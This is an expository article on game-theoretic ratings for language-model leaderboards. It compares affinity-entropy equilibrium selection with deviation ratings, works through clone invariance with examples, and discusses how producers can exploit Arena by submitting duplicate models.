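Adding a copy of an action can change payoff ratings. Suppose we rate actions using the plain maximum-entropy coarse correlated equilibrium of the road game, in which both drivers toss coins and every action has a rating of 1/2. If we then list "left" twice for the row driver, choosing uniformly among all six combinations is no longer an equilibrium, because the column driver could match two times in three by always keeping left. The maximum-entropy equilibrium shifts, and the column driver's ratings become 2/3 for left and 1/2 for right. The stricter version that Marris and colleagues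 recommend passes this test, but in a zero-sum game it reduces to the Nash average and so has the same gap.

### An entropy that counts copies once

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* still selects a single equilibrium but corrects the measure of randomness. Its game has a king, who picks a model, a rebel, who picks a model to challenge it, and a prompt player. The king gets u, which ranges from −1 for a clear loss to 1 for a clear win, and the prompt player gets |u|. The rebel gets −u, except that a rebel who picks the same model as the king gets −1, the payoff for a clear loss. Without this exception, the king and rebel could both settle on the same strong model. Every prompt would then produce a tie, and the prompt player would have no reason to prefer any prompt. A model's rating is the amount the king would gain by switching to it, so the highest possible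 rating in an equilibrium is 0.

The new measure, affinity entropy, starts from a table K of similarities between a player's actions. Kᵢⱼ is 1 if actions i and j are clones and close to 0 if they are very different. In the version that the researchers used,

H(x) = 1 − Σᵢ (Σⱼ Kᵢⱼxⱼ / Lⱼ)², with Lⱼ = √(Σᵢ Kᵢⱼ²).

Suppose the actions fall into groups of exact clones, with no similarity between groups. For a group of n clones with total weight w, each Lⱼ is √n, so each clone's inner sum is w/√n. Its square is w²/n, and the n clones together contribute w². Therefore

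H(x) = 1 − (the sum of w² over the groups).

The measure depends only on each group's total weight. If the actions are A and two clones of B, equal weights of 1/3 give 1 − (1/9 + 4/9) = 4/9. The maximum is 1/2, reached when A has weight 1/2 and the clones share the other 1/2 in any proportion. Shannon entropy would instead be highest when all three weights are 1/3.

Because any division among clones is equally good, affinity entropy alone doesn't pick out one strategy. The researchers use it to choose where the logit path starts. They find a strategy t with the greatest affinity entropy and replace the logit rule with

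pᵢ = tᵢ exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ tⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

At a very high temperature τ, players follow t instead of choosing uniformly. In the stag hunt with four ways of hunting stag, t gives those four actions a total probability of 1/2. The ln 4 term therefore disappears from the equation for the path, and both hunters end up hunting hare, as they did before the stag action was split. For coarse correlated equilibria, the selected equilibrium is the one closest to t, as measured by relative entropy.

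### The test on 17 models

They tried this on arena-hard, a set of 500 user prompts that its makers chose for separating strong models. Seventeen models from 2024 answered each prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged every pair of answers eight times, four in each order in case it favoured the answer it saw first, for a total of about 544,000 judgments.

The researchers then tried to lower Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating by adding up to 500 copies of existing prompts, favouring those on which it did worst. Before they added any copies, the equilibrium rankings differed little from Elo, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. With 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro's Elo rank had already dropped sharply. Under both equilibrium methods it stayed first throughout, alone in the Nash version and tied with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in the coarse correlated version. When the researchers went back to Shannon's entropy,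 the equilibrium rankings changed too.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the winner, and language models tend to prefer their own writing. The researchers warn against treating the order as an objective assessment. The bias doesn't undermine the result about copies, which follows from the mathematics whoever does the judging. All 17 models are now old, so the ranking doesn't show how current ones compare.

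The same data show how much the ratings depend on which equilibrium is selected. The game has 80 pure equilibria, which come from five pairings of a prompt with a king's model. Each pairing forms an equilibrium with any of the 16 other models as the rebel's choice. If one model wins outright against all the others on a single prompt, that alone creates 16 equilibria, because the king and the prompt player already have their highest possible payoff and the rebel gets −1 whatever it does. A leaderboard based on one of these equilibria would rank 17 models by their answers to one prompt.

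The researchers also found 127 other mixed equilibria by searching for ones whose ratings were as different from each other as possible. They then compared how well each player would do by playing their part in one equilibrium while the others might be playing their parts in any of the 128. The equilibrium their method selects had the highest total payoff, so it was the least risky. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because a search that pushes ratings apart probably finds lopsided equilibria, and the selected one could easily be safer than those. The test also used approximate equilibria, in which a player could still gain up to 0.01 by changing strategy.

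The guarantee covers only exact copies. In another test, the researchers changed each copy's payoffs by random amounts of up to 0.01. At the similarity setting they used, these near-copies hardly count as similar, so the starting point treats them as separate prompts. The rankings still changed only gradually, even with 1,000 added prompts. This stability probably comes from the equilibrium itself, since the entropy measure could not have distinguished the near-copies from unrelated prompts.

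### Rating without selecting an equilibrium

Marris and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on deviation ratings, avoid choosing an equilibrium. They look only at what players would gain by declining a mediator's advice. If the mediator draws joint actions a from σ, player p's gain from committing to action a′ instead is

δₚ(a′) = Σₐ σ(a) [Gₚ(a′, a₋ₚ) − Gₚ(a)],

where a₋ₚ stands for the other players' actions. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no gain is above 0. The method makes the gains as small as possible, starting with the largest:

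1. Find the distributions σ that minimise the largest gain over all players and actions. This is a linear program.
2. Some actions have a gain that cannot go below this minimum. Make it their rating and hold it fixed from now on.
3. Minimise the largest gain among the remaining actions, and continue until every action has a rating.

Several distributions may survive to the end, but they all give the same ratings, by the same midpoint argument as before. Suppose two surviving distributions had different lists of gains. Gains are linear in σ, so the distribution halfway between them has the average gains. At the largest gain where the two lists disagree about which actions have it, some action has that gain in one list and a smaller one in the other, so fewer actions have it at the midpoint. The midpoint would then be better than both distributions, which contradicts the assumption that both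 were the best possible.

In the road game, let m be the probability that the drivers match. A driver who declines the advice and always keeps left expects a payoff of q, the probability that the other driver keeps left, for a gain of q − m. The gain from always keeping right is 1 − q − m. Either q or 1 − q is at least 1/2, and m is at most 1, so the larger gain is at least −1/2. A fair light reaches this bound with m = 1 and q = 1/2, so every action is rated −1/2.

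If we list "left" twice for the row driver, the light can split left's total probability of 1/2 between the two versions in any way, so infinitely many distributions are optimal. All five ratings are −1/2. If we add a version of "left" with the handbrake on, which lowers its driver's payoff by 0.1, its rating is −0.6.

The ratings are less informative in the stag hunt. In the strictest equilibrium, both hunters are advised to hunt stag with probability 3/4 and both to hunt hare with probability 1/4. A hunter who ignores the advice and commits to either animal loses 3/4 on average, so stag and hare are both rated −3/4. A deviation rating measures how much a player loses by committing to an action when everyone else follows a stable plan, not which action would be best for the group.

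Marris and colleagues prove that deviation ratings exist and are unique in every finite game, with any number of players, and that they are never above 0. They also prove these properties:

- **Dominance.** An action that is never worse than another has at least as high a rating.
- **Clones.** Copying an action changes no rating, and the copy gets the same rating as the original.
- **Mixtures.** If we add an action that is equivalent to randomizing over existing ones, its rating is the weighted average of theirs, and the other ratings stay the same.
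- **Offsets.** Adding an amount to a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do changes nothing. The neighbour who pays each hunter 5 whenever the other one goes after hare made hare payoff-dominant, but that payment has no effect on deviation ratings.

The ratings do depend on the units used for each player's payoffs, because the method compares gains across players. In the game where the firms profit only if they adopt the same standard, Red pays the first firm 100 and the second 1, and Blue pays each 32. The second firm's two actions then tie at −0.97. If we count the first firm's profits in hundreds, the second firm's ratings become −0.24 for Blue and −24.2 for Red, even though its own payoffs haven't changed.

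### What happens in zero-sum games

According to Marris and colleagues, deviation ratings in a two-player zero-sum game equal the Nash averages minus the value of the game. Their proof relies on all equilibria having the same value, from which they conclude that the choice of equilibrium doesn't matter. This holds for any agent that appears in some equilibrium, but other agents can score differently against different equilibria, as the examples with duplicated agents showed.

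In the three-agent example, A and B draw with each other, A beats C by 2 and B beats C by 1. The first round of the method gives A and B a rating of 0. The second round minimizes C's gain, so C always faces A and gets a rating of −2, compared with a Nash average of −1.5. Adding a copy of A or B leaves C's rating at −2.

With the fourth agent D, which loses to A by 1 and to B by 2, the second round minimizes the larger of C's and D's gains. An even mixture of A and B does this, so C and D are both rated −3/2. They stay tied however many copies of A or B are entered, whereas entering B nine times put D well below C under Nash averaging. The claimed equality between the two methods is therefore wrong in such cases, but the difference favors deviation ratings, which have the invariance that Nash averaging was supposed to have.

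### What the designer still has to choose

Both methods need a payoff for every pair of models on every prompt. Arena collects votes on only one pair for most prompts, so neither method can run directly on its data. Marris and colleagues instead used LiveBench, a benchmark that scores each model on 18 tasks, and took the difference between two models' scores as the margin. Four models from 2024 tied for first place, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each was especially good at a particular task, as Anthropic's model was at writing code and Google's at summarising.

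Once the payoffs are available, deviation ratings are easier to compute reliably than ratings that follow the logit path. A game with 500 prompts and 17 models has 144,500 combinations of actions and needs at most 534 linear programs, one for each action. The time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, though rounding errors can build up because each program takes the earlier results as fixed. To follow the logit path, *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* lowers the temperature in steps of 5% until the result is close enough to an equilibrium. Because the temperature never rises, this procedure could lose the path wherever the path doubles back. The researchers say the method can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware.

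The methods also assume different things about the players. The logit path assumes that players choose independently, make errors of a particular form and have payoffs in a common unit. Deviation ratings assume a mediator who can coordinate models with prompts, an assumption that makes ties more likely.

As an extreme case, suppose there are only two models and 100 prompts, and A wins outright on 99 of them and B on the other one. The mediator can choose B's prompt half the time and tell both model players to use B, and otherwise choose one of A's prompts and tell both to use A. A player who ignores the mediator and always uses the same model loses half the time, whichever model it is, so A and B are both rated −1/2. With only two models, the 99 prompts that A wins are exact clones, so a method that ignores clones counts them as one prompt. Adding more models would usually reveal differences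 between the prompts. Still, somebody choosing a model for everyday questions would not consider A and B equal.

The other method has trouble with the same case for a different reason. Its similarity table compares actions using only the payoffs of the player who chooses them, and the prompt player gets 1 whenever the two models differ, whichever one wins. All 100 prompts therefore count as clones, including the one that B wins, and any division of weight among them is an equally good starting point. An even division gives A a rating of 0 and B a rating of −0.98, but a division with more than half the weight on B's prompt ranks B first. Such an exact coincidence is unlikely with 17 models, and comparing all three players' payoffs would remove it.

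The prompt player's payoff is the designer's most important choice, because no theorem determines what it should be. In Marris and colleagues' Atari comparison, rewarding the task player for separating the agents rather than for lowering their scores cut the tie for first place from four agents to three, Agent57, MuZero and a version of R2D2. The human player, 18th on plain averages, came seventh. Rewarding separation ignores games that no agent can play well, but it also gives weight to any game that one unusual agent masters.

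Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging gives users no way to weight tasks by importance. This objection applies equally to both newer methods. If half of all users ask for help with code, an evaluator may want code to count for half of the rating, but an invariant method gives the same ratings whether those prompts appear once or a million times.

### Do better ratings lead to better models?

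Developers try to climb leaderboards, so a rating also influences what they build. The paper that introduced the affinity-entropy method simulated this with models and prompts that drew on several separate skills. At each step, a new model joined only if it took first place. With Elo ratings, models kept improving at whichever skill was most common in the initial prompts. When the simulation also added the prompts that best separated the existing models on average, the specialisation got worse. With equilibrium ratings, the emphasis moved from one skill to another, and the models became more rounded.

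Marris and colleagues ran a similar test with populations of eight random strategies for small games, repeatedly replacing the lowest-rated quarter with new ones. In a three-player version of poker, both plain averages and deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium. In Sheriff, a bargaining game that is not zero-sum, only deviation ratings did. These are toy models of development, but they support the main argument for invariance, that an average rewards improvement on whatever the test contains most of.

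There is little independent evidence on the newer methods. The 2026 comparison by Lanctot and colleagues, in which Elo was consistently reliable and Nash averaging did badly, tested neither of them. The newer methods may share some of Nash averaging's weakness, since the model ratings in the arena-hard study also depended heavily on a small subset of the prompts. Rewarding prompts for separating models should at least keep out those that no model can answer.

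### Copies that differ by luck

On a real leaderboard, two copies of a model rarely have identical results, because each meets different voters. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, study how producers can exploit this. They assume that Arena's statistical model is exactly right, so with unlimited votes the ranking would be correct however many copies anyone submitted. With limited votes, each extra copy gives its producer another chance to rank high by luck.

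If two producers have equally good models that are better than all the rest, each comes first half the time. If one of them submits a second copy, it has two of the three best entries and comes first two times in three. The margins on Arena are small enough for luck to matter. In early 2026 the top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the model in 20th place, and each pair of models had typically been compared in tens to hundreds of votes. When another team submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena, one ranked several places above the other.

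Exact clone invariance doesn't solve this problem, because copies with different measured results are not clones in the payoff table. Hays and colleagues propose that each producer rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a producer submits two copies and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores higher, it keeps its score. If the second scores higher, both get the first one's score. In both cases the producer's best score is the first copy's, so submitting the second copy doesn't improve it.

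They prove that under this rule a producer can gain little by doing anything other than submitting each distinct model once. The upper bound on the gain is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes halve it. Honest rankings also make the leaderboard more accurate, because they add the producer's knowledge to the votes. The rule works only if the arena knows which models come from the same producer.
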